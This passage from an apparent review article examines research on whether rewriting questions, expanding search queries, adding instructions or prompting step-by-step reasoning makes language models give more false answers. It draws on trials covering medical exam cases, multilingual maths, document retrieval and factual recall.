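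Lin and colleagues also counted repaired and broken answers among the OlympiadBench problems on which neither pair agreed. Rewriting with their usual instruction, which shortens the problem, repaired 31.0% and broke 2.8%. Rewriting with another instruction, which keeps the full length and spells out implicit conditions, repaired 29.4% and broke 1.4%. If this group had about 146 problems, as it did in the run for which group sizes were published, the instructions broke four and two answers respectively, too few to rank them.

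These low rates are weak evidence of the risk on other problems, because Qwen3-8B had solved only about 4% of this group and so had few correct answers that could become wrong.

On OlympiadBench, more than a third of the answers were wrong even when the first two had agreed. PIVOT returns agreed answers without trying a rewrite, but the table suggests that a rewrite would seldom have corrected the wrong ones.

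### Lost constraints and invented details

One example from Lin and colleagues shows how a rewrite can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the original problem, 50 people join a football club, 60 join a table tennis club and 70 join at least one of the two. The task is to find the probability that a football club member also joined the table tennis club. Since 50 + 60 − 70 = 40 people joined both, the answer is 40/50, or 0.8, and the model got it right.

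The rewriting instruction was to shorten the question but keep the important numbers. The rewrite kept none of them, leaving only the question of how likely a football club member was to have joined the table tennis club too. The problem had been solvable with its original constraints. The answering model pointed out that the rewritten question gave no data, but then assumed a hypothetical group of 100 people, with 60 in the football club and 20 in both, and gave 1/3 as its final answer.

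Singh and colleagues measured both lost and invented facts on a larger scale. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had a model retell each one as clinical prose, as a patient's account that emphasizes worries about money and work, and as a patient's account that emphasizes family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose among four options. In the rewriting trial, the researchers told each model to turn the account into a clinical note, keeping every symptom, number and finding and adding nothing. The model then answered from the note without seeing the account.

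Eleven of the models could follow this procedure. Rewriting raised their average accuracy on the patients' accounts from 54.7% to 58.6%. On clinical prose, which was already in the target style, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.3%.

Rewriting recovered 56.8% of the questions that a model got right in the clinical voice but wrong in a patient's voice, but it broke 19.8% of the answers that were already right in the patient's voice. The two percentages can't be subtracted because they refer to different sets of questions. Accuracy in the patient's voice was 54.7% before rewriting, so rewriting broke almost 11 answers per 100 questions. Accuracy still rose by about four points, so rewriting must have repaired nearly 15 per 100. Some of these changes would follow any change to the prompt, since a short instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking broke 8.6% of right answers without any rewriting.

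The gain may also come partly from the exam's original question sentence, which the model answering from the note received and the patients' accounts often reworded. Rewriting still gained 3.3 points in the 207 cases where both patients' accounts already contained that sentence, so the sentence explains only part of the improvement. A model wrote the accounts in imitation of patients, and real ones might be easier or harder to rewrite.

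The notes contained many invented details. Of the rewrites of patients' accounts, 34% stated a numerical age that the account didn't give, typically about eight years off. About half of the accounts gave no numerical age, and the rewriting model supplied one for roughly 70% of those. An invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose appeared in 29% of the rewrites of the money-and-work accounts and in 19% of the others. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam case, which suggests that the models sometimes reproduced it from their training data.

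These inventions are hallucinations even when the final answer is right, because the note attributes to the patient something the patient never said. In a sample audited by another model, each medically relevant addition was associated with a 1.0-point lower chance of a correct answer, after controlling for the question, the model and the share of facts kept. The rewrites of patients' accounts averaged about three such additions. If the relationship is causal, the additions lowered accuracy by nearly three points, and a rewriter that added nothing might have raised it by almost seven points instead of four.

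Lost facts also did damage. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts in clinical prose but only 84% and 81% of those in the two patient voices. The effect of such losses is clearer in another trial from the same study, in which the model filled in a form with fields such as symptoms, medications and test results, then answered from it. The forms kept only about three-quarters of the facts.

| What the answering model received | Accuracy, all voices | Lost answers recovered | Right answers broken |
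|---|---|---|---|
| Account as told | 57.9% | | |
| Clinical rewrite only | 60.2% | 56.8% | 19.8% |
| Completed form only | 53.1% | 43.4% | 27.5% |
| Account and completed form | 58.3% | 35.4% | 15.1% |

Ten of the eleven models did significantly worse when given only the form, a clear case of a fixed change increasing the total number of wrong answers. The loss disappeared when the models had the account as well as the form, as we would expect from the information argument. However, the test is multiple choice, so it measures wrong choices of diagnosis or treatment, not false statements.

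### When the rewriter has seen the answer

The information argument does not apply if the rewriter receives more than the question. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had one model remove the answer from a background passage for each question, then gave the passage to a second model, which rewrote the question. The answering model received only the rewritten question.

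Rewriting raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.2% on chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Across 19 answering models and 15 question sets, the average gain was 13 points. Accuracy rose in at least 222 of 243 pairings of a model and a question set, and all the falls were on question sets newer than the models' training data. Majurski and Matuszek don't report how many wrong answers rewriting corrected or how many correct answers it made wrong, so it could have done some harm despite the gains.

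The rewriting model had also seen the correct answer. Its instructions listed the question, the answer and the passage as inputs, and prohibited it from giving the answer away. But a rewrite can hint at the answer without stating it. For example, the model changed a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals into one about which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. Neither the original question nor the edited passage mentions the spectrum. A rewriter that hadn't seen the expected answer could just as well have asked about the lasers' power or purpose.

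A model judge discarded rewrites that gave away more than the original question did, which should have caught the most obvious hints. It also discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original question, or whose answer differed too much from the original answer. This second check affects any estimate of harm because it removes the rewrites that change what is being asked. A live system can't compare a rewrite's answer with the correct one, so it would have to use some of the rewrites that this trial discarded.

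In a further test, the answering model used the passage to rewrite the question and then answered it in the same response. The gain disappeared, and Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering need to be separate steps. But the model presumably couldn't see the correct answer while rewriting, so the gain would also have disappeared if it had come from hints about the answer. Repeating the main trial with a rewriter that sees the passage but not the answer would distinguish the two explanations. Until then, the result is weak evidence that rewriting from background material is safe in practice.

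### Fixed and learned rewriting on the same questions

In *Rewrite What Matters*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) count broken answers for several methods on the same questions, which is unusual. They gave maths problems in 11 languages to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The simplest fixed method translates every problem into English. Their own system, mRewriter-R1, adapts its changes to each problem. It may translate all or part of the text, then reorganise the facts, then clarify vague references. During training, the rewriter gets a reward when a separate model, which is not itself trained, answers the final version correctly.

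On 2,750 problems, the learned rewriter corrected 402 wrong answers and made 110 correct answers wrong. Two other methods each made more than 220 correct answers wrong. One of them adds examples that shift gradually from the problem's language into English, which isn't strictly rewriting the question. It raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 69.7%, a net gain of about 125 problems, so it must have corrected roughly 345 or more wrong answers.

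The learned rewriter's net gain of 292 problems equals 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.8-point rise in its average accuracy. The averages combine three runs, and the count may come from a single run.

Translating every question before answering it can lower accuracy in some languages even when the average barely changes. On a reading comprehension test in ten languages, average accuracy went from 75.6% to 75.4% with translation. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Russian, but fell from 60.8% to 52.8% for Hindi and from 71.2% to 66.0% for Thai. Each language had 250 questions, so the drop for Hindi amounts to 20 fewer correct answers.

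Even the learned rewriter dropped at least one number from about 11% of the maths problems it rewrote, though some of these numbers may have reappeared in another form, such as a word in place of a digit. More than 95% of the rewrites scored as very close in meaning to the originals, but that score compares numerical summaries of whole texts, so a missing number may barely change it even if the problem becomes unsolvable. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the constraints.

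One example also shows the value of keeping the original question available. In a Chinese problem about a mother called Emily and her daughter Amy, the rewriter's first step, a translation, named them both Emily. Its third step restored the name Amy. The name couldn't have been recovered from the faulty translation alone, but the system uses its earlier turns as well as the latest version.

### When rewriting adds errors

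The trials differ less than their headlines suggest once the starting accuracy is taken into account. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right without rewriting, b the share of those right answers that rewriting breaks, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

change in error rate = a × b − (1 − a) × r

and errors increase when a is greater than r / (r + b).

For the patients' accounts in Singh and colleagues, b is 0.198 and r is about 0.33, so rewriting would increase errors if the starting accuracy were above about 62%. Rewriting helped on these accounts, where the models started at 54.7%, and slightly harmed accuracy on clinical prose, where they started at 64.5%. Both results fit the threshold, but partly by luck, because clinical prose has its own values of b and r. For the learned rewriter in Qi and colleagues, the same calculation gives a threshold of about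 87%. Accuracy on English problems started almost exactly there and still improved, so b and r must vary with the type of question.

Questions with settled answers are poor candidates for rewriting, because those answers are often right already and the wrong ones are hard to fix. Rewrites that drop constraints or invent details raise b, and so do weak rewriting models. The extreme case is the one model that Singh and colleagues left out of their averages.

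OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, lost 37.9 points when it had to rewrite the question first. Without it, the other 11 models gained an average of 2.2 points; with it, the average is a loss of about 1.2. Most of OpenBioLLM's drop was due to formatting, since only 23% of its final answers could be read as a choice of option. If the unreadable answers were all counted as wrong, about 41% of the readable ones were right, compared with 47% of all its answers without rewriting. There is therefore little sign that rewriting made the model far more prone to false medical claims, though it did make the model far less useful.

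Ministral-8B, a less extreme case, produced usable rewrites but lost 3.3 points overall. It invented details in 39% of its rewrites of patients' accounts, the highest rate of any model. Gemma-3-12b had the lowest rate, 5%, but gained only 0.8 points.

The earlier trials by Deng and colleagues also suggest that the rewriter's ability matters. Vicuna, a small open model, scored four or five points higher on several tasks when GPT-4 rephrased the questions than when Vicuna did. On one task, judging whether statements about sport were plausible, both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with their own rephrased questions than with the originals.

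A stronger answering model may benefit less from rewriting. Qi and colleagues found that translating every maths problem into English raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 36.7% to 62.3%, but a 32-billion-parameter model's only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Most of the models in these recent trials are small by current standards. A developer who adds a fixed rewriting step before a leading model, on questions it usually gets right, can expect less benefit than these trials report, but any condition the rewriter drops will still be missing from the prompt.

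## Rewriting a question before a document search

Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A shop's chatbot might search the shop's help pages, for example. In such systems the rewrite often goes only to the search engine, while the answering model receives the original question and the documents found:

x → x′ → documents
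x + documents → y

A faulty rewrite can then affect the answer only through the documents the search returns. If the search misses the right document, the model may guess from what it learned in training. If it returns a document on a related subject, the model may answer from that. In a hypothetical example, a customer asks how long a refund takes, and the rewrite adds "for international orders". The search finds the page on international orders, and the model accurately repeats that page's 30-day wait to a domestic customer, for whom it is wrong.

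Most studies of rewriting for search evaluate only the list of retrieved documents, so they measure search quality and not hallucination. They usually report nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the first ten results include more of the relevant documents and rank them nearer the top. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it isn't among the first ten.

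### One instruction, three collections

In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested a fixed rewrite of the kind companies commonly use. Kotte instructed Ministral 8B, a small language model, to make each question clearer and add relevant context while keeping its intent. Kotte used two dense retrievers, search engines that turn each text into a list of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Each ran with and without extra training on finance questions, making four engines in all.

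On 648 finance questions, rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 9.0%, and all four engines did worse. On 300 scientific claims, it had no significant effect. On 50 questions about COVID research, it raised the score by 5.1%, but this gain is uncertain because its p-value of 0.024 is above the 0.017 threshold adjusted for three comparisons, and one of the four engines did slightly worse. The loss on finance questions is much better supported. On one engine that had lost 10.3% in the main test, the loss was 7.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites and 8.0% when Kotte turned off the randomness in Ministral's output.

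These percentages are relative. On that engine, the finance score fell from 0.500 to 0.448. Rewriting made the search noticeably worse for 34.7% of the questions and better for 18.8%, and left the rest about the same.

Kotte also calculated the score of a system that always picked whichever query searched better, the original or the rewrite. The average change from rewriting can then be split into gains and losses, much as a change in errors can be split into repaired and broken answers. The gains are this system's score minus the score for never rewriting, and the losses are its score minus the score for always rewriting.

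| Collection | Never rewrite | Always rewrite | Perfect choice | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.530 | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| Scientific claims | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| COVID research | 0.513 | 0.559 | 0.594 | 0.081 | 0.035 |

On finance questions, the losses from rewriting were nearly three times as large as the gains. On scientific claims, the average stayed flat because the gains and losses cancelled out.

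Compared with never rewriting, even a perfect choice of which questions to rewrite would add only about 3 points out of 100 to the finance score and about 8 to the COVID score. Kotte trained a simple classifier to predict which rewrites would do harm, and gave it information about the relevant documents that no live system would have. Using the classifier to choose was no better on finance questions than never rewriting.

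### Drift away from the documents' words

In one of Kotte's examples, a user asked about moving stock into a Roth IRA, a type of US retirement account. Both the question and the relevant document used the word "transfer", but the rewrite changed it to "rollover", and the score fell from 1 to 0. Another user asked whether doing your "homework" on stocks makes sense. The rewrite changed this to "conducting independent research", and the search lost a document that contained the user's phrase.

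Other rewrites changed the subject. Ministral rewrote a personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works to be about e-commerce platforms, which the user hadn't mentioned. A general question about the paper version of the 1099 tax form became one about the 1099-NEC, a particular variant. Both scores fell to 0.

On the COVID collection, changing the vocabulary often helped. One question used "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, while most of the documents used "COVID-19". The rewrite used "COVID-19" too, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

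Kotte's explanation is that a rewrite does harm when it moves the question's vocabulary away from that of the documents, and helps when it moves it closer. The main measure is

overlap = distinct question words found in the relevant documents ÷ distinct question words

The original Roth IRA question has ten distinct words. If the relevant document contained all of them, the overlap would be 1. The rewrite has nine. If the document contained all of them except "rollover", the overlap would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

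Across the finance questions, average overlap fell from 0.564 to 0.550, a small but statistically significant drop. For questions of about 11 words, that is a net loss of about one matching word per seven questions. Nearly all rewrites swapped at least one word, including about 96% of those that improved the search, so swapping words is not harmful in itself.

The overlap measure also predicts poorly which rewrites do harm. The classifier that used it rated a randomly chosen harmful rewrite as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vocabulary drift convincingly explains the "homework" example, but several of the worst rewrites also changed what the user was asking. "Rollover" may be one of them, since in US retirement saving it usually means moving money out of another retirement account.

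The wording of the rewriting instruction affected the results. Kotte compared three versions of it on the finance questions and counted any fall in the score as harm.

| Instruction | Searches made worse |
|---|---|
| Minimal: keep technical terms, names and numbers, and add no constraints | 23.6% |
| Standard: clarify and add relevant context | 35.3% |
| Aggressive: write a detailed version, adding context freely | 42.4% |

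The order fits the result from Cho and colleagues, whose "expand" instruction did the most harm. Vocabulary overlap doesn't predict this order, because the minimal instruction reduced overlap slightly more than the standard one. A developer who must use a fixed rewrite would probably do less harm with the minimal version, though it still made almost a quarter of the searches worse.

### Searching with an invented answer

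Some methods lengthen the query instead of rewording it. For the question "What are the side effects of Tylenol?", a method called HyDE has a language model write a made-up passage about the drug's side effects and searches for documents that resemble it. Query2Doc, a similar method, attaches the passage to the original question. The passage can contain false statements and still help the search, as long as it resembles the right document more closely than the question does.

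In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (2023), Weller, Lo and colleagues found that these expansions tend to help weak search engines and harm strong ones. On a set of web searches, HyDE raised a weak engine's nDCG@10 from 0.384 to 0.572 and lowered a strong one's from 0.717 to 0.677. On finance questions, the strong engine's score fell from 0.459 to 0.312. They suggest that the added words help an engine find more of the relevant documents but make it harder to tell which are the most relevant. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also reports larger gains for weaker engines.

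A larger comparison supports part of this account. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods under the same conditions on nine collections, with GPT-4.1 writing the added text. BM25 matches exact words, SPLADE++ adds related terms to the query on its own, and BGE is a dense retriever.

| Search engine | Original query | Range of the ten methods |
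|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.421 | 0.471 to 0.526 |
| SPLADE++ | 0.539 | 0.495 to 0.521 |
| BGE, on eight collections | 0.599 | 0.580 to 0.624 |

All ten methods improved BM25's average but made SPLADE++ worse. With SPLADE++, they still found a slightly larger share of the relevant documents further down the list. This would be expected if extra words widen the search but make the ranking less accurate. An answering model given only the first few results would be affected mostly by the worse ranking.

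The BGE averages exclude DL-HARD, a collection of hard web searches. On that collection, the original queries scored only 0.178 and found 23% of the relevant documents, while every expansion method found at least 83%. A gap that large suggests a fault in the baseline run. All ten methods appear to beat the original query when DL-HARD is included, but three do worse when it is excluded.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous questions

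A model can write a useful made-up answer only if it knows something about the subject. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) asked the query-expanding model each question directly, then grouped the questions by whether it answered correctly. The table shows the change in nDCG@10, in points out of 100, on a set of web searches with Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

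| Search engine and method | Model didn't know the answer | Model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, made-up answer | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| BM25, reworded question | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Dense retriever, made-up answer | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| Dense retriever, reworded question | −7.1 | −3.4 |

According to Abe and colleagues, much of the damage from made-up answers comes from wrong names. Search engines give names a lot of weight, so an answer that names the wrong person retrieves documents about that person. "How" questions seldom depend on a name, and with BM25, made-up answers still helped on the ones the model couldn't answer. Rewording a question requires less knowledge than answering it, and the results of rewording with BM25 depended less on whether the model knew the answer.

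A model that knows the answer may get the question right even after a bad search, but it depends on the documents when it doesn't know, and expansion did worst on those questions. This could increase hallucination, but that is an inference, since Abe and colleagues measured only the search.

Ambiguous names cause a related problem. A model expanding a question about "Michael Jordan" would probably add words about basketball, which would push down documents about the computer scientist. Abe and colleagues found that expanding questions about ambiguous names usually helped or did no harm for the most popular meaning, but was less effective for rarer ones. With the dense retriever, made-up answers cut the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results by 17 points for names with two or three meanings and by about 26 points for those with four or more.

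### Keeping the original search

Several of these losses come from searching with the altered query alone. *Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on about 512,000 simulated company documents, using a dense retriever and a second model that reordered its results. At least one relevant document appeared in the first ten results for 39.2% of searches with the original question and 41.9% with Query2Doc. Query2Doc fixed 14.8% of the searches that had failed, or about 9 in every 100 questions. Because the net gain was under 3 per 100, it must also have caused about 6 per 100 to fail that had worked before.

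Running both searches and merging the results raised the share to 47.9%. Shanian and colleagues also simulated an adaptive system that needs less computation. It searches with the original question first and adds Query2Doc only if the best result has a low score. This system reached 43.6% while expanding 39% of the questions. It also improved the answers' F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 1.9 points over searching with the original question alone.

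*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) reports better results for fixed rewriting. Having GPT-4o apply HyDE to every question generally improved the search, but letting the system decide case by case worked even better.

### From the search to the answer

Whether a worse search leads to more false answers depends on what the answering model does when the evidence is missing. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) deleted the correct answer from the text given to the answering model. F1 fell by 28 to 64 points more than when they deleted a random stretch of the same length. The experiment altered the documents, not the question, but it shows how heavily these models depended on finding the answer in the text.

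*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that decide for themselves when to search, using questions that had been reworded or given spelling errors. On questions that require several facts, spelling errors lowered one system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. Rewording by people could also change whether a system searched at all. These alterations did not come from a rewriting step, and the answering model also read the altered questions, so the search may not account for the whole loss in accuracy.

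Some systems give the rewrite to the answering model along with the documents, so a poor rewrite can worsen the answer even when the search succeeds. In *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025), GPT-4o's rewrites worked well for searching but led to worse answers than rewrites by people, even though the answering model received the correct documents in both cases. In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions in conversations, adding the user's last message to the rewrite improved every measure of answer quality, including faithfulness to the documents, though by at most 0.014.

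The claim that a fixed rewrite can worsen a search and so lead to a false answer is therefore an inference from studies of the separate steps. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement, but it points to a different danger. It tested whether models admit that they lack an answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and let the models search a copy of its wiki from March 2025. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared only on pages created later, so the right response was to abstain.

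One of these questions asks how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the wiki copy described only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. After searching it, one model replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give 0 points. Another replied that the pages didn't contain the answer.

Searching documents made most models more likely to abstain when they should. Thakur and colleagues then added query rewriting and a step that reorders the results by relevance. All 12 models they tested this way abstained correctly on fewer of the unanswerable questions. When they no longer abstained, the models denied that something in the question existed or gave an unsupported answer.

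The comparison adds two steps at once, so rewriting may not have caused the whole fall. Missed documents can't explain it, because no document in the collection held the answer. The added steps may have brought up pages that looked more relevant, which made the models more likely to answer from them. Giving the models ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, a rewrite could increase hallucination even when it doesn't make the search worse.

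## Instructions added to an unaltered question

Many systems keep the user's wording and add an instruction to it, such as "think step by step" or "answer briefly":

instruction + x → y

The answering model still has every name, number and condition in the question x, so its errors can't come from a detail a rewriter dropped or invented. A general instruction contains no information about the right answer. If accuracy changes, the instruction must have affected how well the model uses what it learned in training, or how readily it answers instead of abstaining.

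### Errors on facts the model can state

The most direct evidence that extra text can make a model answer incorrectly comes from questions it otherwise gets right every time. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues collected such questions in *HACK* (2025) for three small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B).

Simhi and colleagues started from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions with short answers. Each prompt included three worked examples, and each model answered each question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer only if all six attempts matched the reference exactly. By this standard, the models knew about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and about a third in Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions were borderline, with a mix of right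 and wrong answers.

The models then answered the known questions again, with new text before each question. The table shows how often they were wrong. Each range covers the three models.

| Added text | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for help, and prompts that follow recommended practice | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instructions to be truthful and accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
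| Requests in the voice of a particular person, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about two students who need only a pass mark, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

The recommended-practice prompt describes the model as a knowledgeable assistant, asks for verifiable facts and forbids speculation. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The models normally answered only some of the questions correctly, so the rates in the table amount to between two and four correct answers turning wrong per 100 questions in both datasets.

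The content of the added text mattered surprisingly little. Asking for accuracy did almost as much harm as suggesting that a mediocre score was good enough, possibly because these versions of the models lacked the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions. The instructions may therefore have acted mainly as irrelevant text.

The number of worked examples may also explain some of the errors. The prompts that tested knowledge contained three examples, while the altered prompts contained one. In a separate check, removing all the examples changed the knowledge classification of about a fifth of the questions. Testing a prompt with one example and no added text would show how many of the errors come from having fewer examples alone.

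The trial also cannot estimate the total effect of the instruction to be truthful. It included only questions that the models had originally answered correctly, so it could count answers that became wrong but could not detect corrections. The same instruction might have corrected other answers that the models usually got wrong.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because the marking required an exact match. Simhi and colleagues inspected 40 of them by hand and found one that was essentially right. In a later part of the study, which included model versions trained to follow instructions, they used deliberately strict filters for synonyms and near matches. The filters removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

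To check that the models really held the facts, Simhi and colleagues used *steering*, which changes a model's internal state while it answers. They averaged the internal states behind right answers (F) and behind wrong ones (H), then shifted the state E in the direction of the right ones:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the shift. Steering supplies no missing fact, so it should help mainly when the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and only 5% to 7% of those on facts classified as unknown. The difference supports the classification, though most errors on known facts survived.

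Different prompts caused errors on partly different questions. If two kinds of added text had each turned 100 correct answers wrong, the reported overlap implies that only about 45 to 64 of those answers would have been the same. A developer who replaces one stock instruction with another may therefore correct some errors and introduce others.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These high-certainty errors also occurred in the versions of the models trained to follow instructions. Software that flags only uncertain answers would miss them.

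Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared two wordings of the same questions in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. This seems to contradict the results above, but both findings could be right. The study reworded the questions instead of adding text to them, and it compared the overall distribution of scores, where answers that became wrong can cancel out answers that became right.

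### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting seems more likely than most instructions to reduce errors, because it lets the model work through steps before answering. This obviously helps with arithmetic, but it is less clear why it would help with a question such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", which depends on whether the model recalls that the answer is Oasis.

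Calderon and colleagues found that many factual errors concern facts the model has stored but can't retrieve on demand. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it. For a fact linking Oasis to a club, for example, two questions would ask for the band and two for the club.

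The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly, and at most 20% of those that were not stored.

These recovery rates come from models trained to reason before answering. The study used a chain-of-thought instruction only for GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models. Its scores also exclude abstentions, so they don't measure whether reasoning turned an "I don't know" into a false answer.

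*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for the gains. Generating more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens mean, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. For the Boardwalk question, writing a few sentences about Manchester bands might help the model recall Oasis. The study also improved accuracy by favouring reasoning that contained no false statements. False statements in the reasoning may therefore lead the model to a wrong answer.

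Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared a chain-of-thought instruction with a plain prompt on small open models. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, rose from 80.8% to 91.6%. Both scores are surprisingly high for such a small model, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

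The free-text results depend on the marking method.

| Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Marked by matching text | Marked by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.4% → 81.6% | 85.6% → 85.2% |
| PopQA, on obscure subjects | 30.3% → 35.1% | 48.6% → 65.3% |
| HaluEval | 30.3% → 36.6% | 39.9% → 77.4% |

On TriviaQA, the chain-of-thought instruction made little difference. On HaluEval, accuracy nearly doubled by one measure and rose six points by the other. Chain-of-thought answers are longer, which may make them more likely to be marked correct when marking is based on similar meaning. None of these results suggests a large rise in false answers, but the size of any fall is uncertain.

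The remaining errors were harder to detect with chain-of-thought prompting. A common check is to flag answers to which the model gave a low probability. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time with the plain prompt and 76% with chain-of-thought. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason, the rate fell from 72% to 64%.

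In one example, a model wrongly answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, both with and without the instruction. A detection method gave the answer without reasoning a high hallucination score, but gave the answer with reasoning only an average score. A system that relies on such checks could therefore pass on more false answers even if the model produces fewer.

### Reasoning and the willingness to answer

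A model that reasons may also attempt more questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports right answers, false answers and abstentions separately, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off and on. Switching on built-in reasoning differs from adding "think step by step" to a prompt, but this is the best available evidence on how reasoning affects abstention. The table gives results on SimpleQA, with reasoning off and then on.

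| Model | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |

GPT-5 answered more questions and still gave fewer false answers. Qwen3-8B also gave far fewer, but only because it abstained more.

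With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave both more right answers and more false ones. Gemini got 70% of the questions it attempted wrong without reasoning and 68% wrong with it. But it attempted many more questions with reasoning, so the number of false answers rose by two-thirds.

GPT-5 showed the same pattern on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. Its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and its false answers rose from 10.4% to 15.4%.

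Once a model is reasoning, making it reason for longer can increase false answers further. On SimpleQA, the share of false answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model. Accuracy improved little. The share of false answers fell for two of the 14 models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small DeepSeek model.

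Most of these changes again involved abstention. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had abstained on with less reasoning. For Grok-3 mini, abstentions replaced 93% of the false answers that disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can produce *confirmation bias*, in which a model invents support for its early guess. They asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI association. The model abstained at low reasoning effort, but at high effort it guessed 2005, supported the date with a CV and a list of fellows that it had no way to consult, and gave that wrong date as its answer.

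Their statistical evidence for this is weaker than the example. The wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort, which they interpret as appearing earlier. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer typically appeared after more tokens. The percentages therefore don't show that the model settled on it sooner.

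Some models' results also have a simpler explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes abstained because it ran out of space when its reasoning allowance was small. A larger allowance let it finish, and it then answered whether or not it had the information to answer correctly.

The effect of longer reasoning also seems to depend on the questions. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but allowing more reasoning didn't increase the rate. For example, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Comparing different models is weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off in one model, because the models differ in other ways.

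### Warnings against guessing

If false answers rise because a model attempts more questions, telling it to abstain when unsure should reduce them. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". In a further run on SimpleQA, they removed this instruction and simply asked for the answer.

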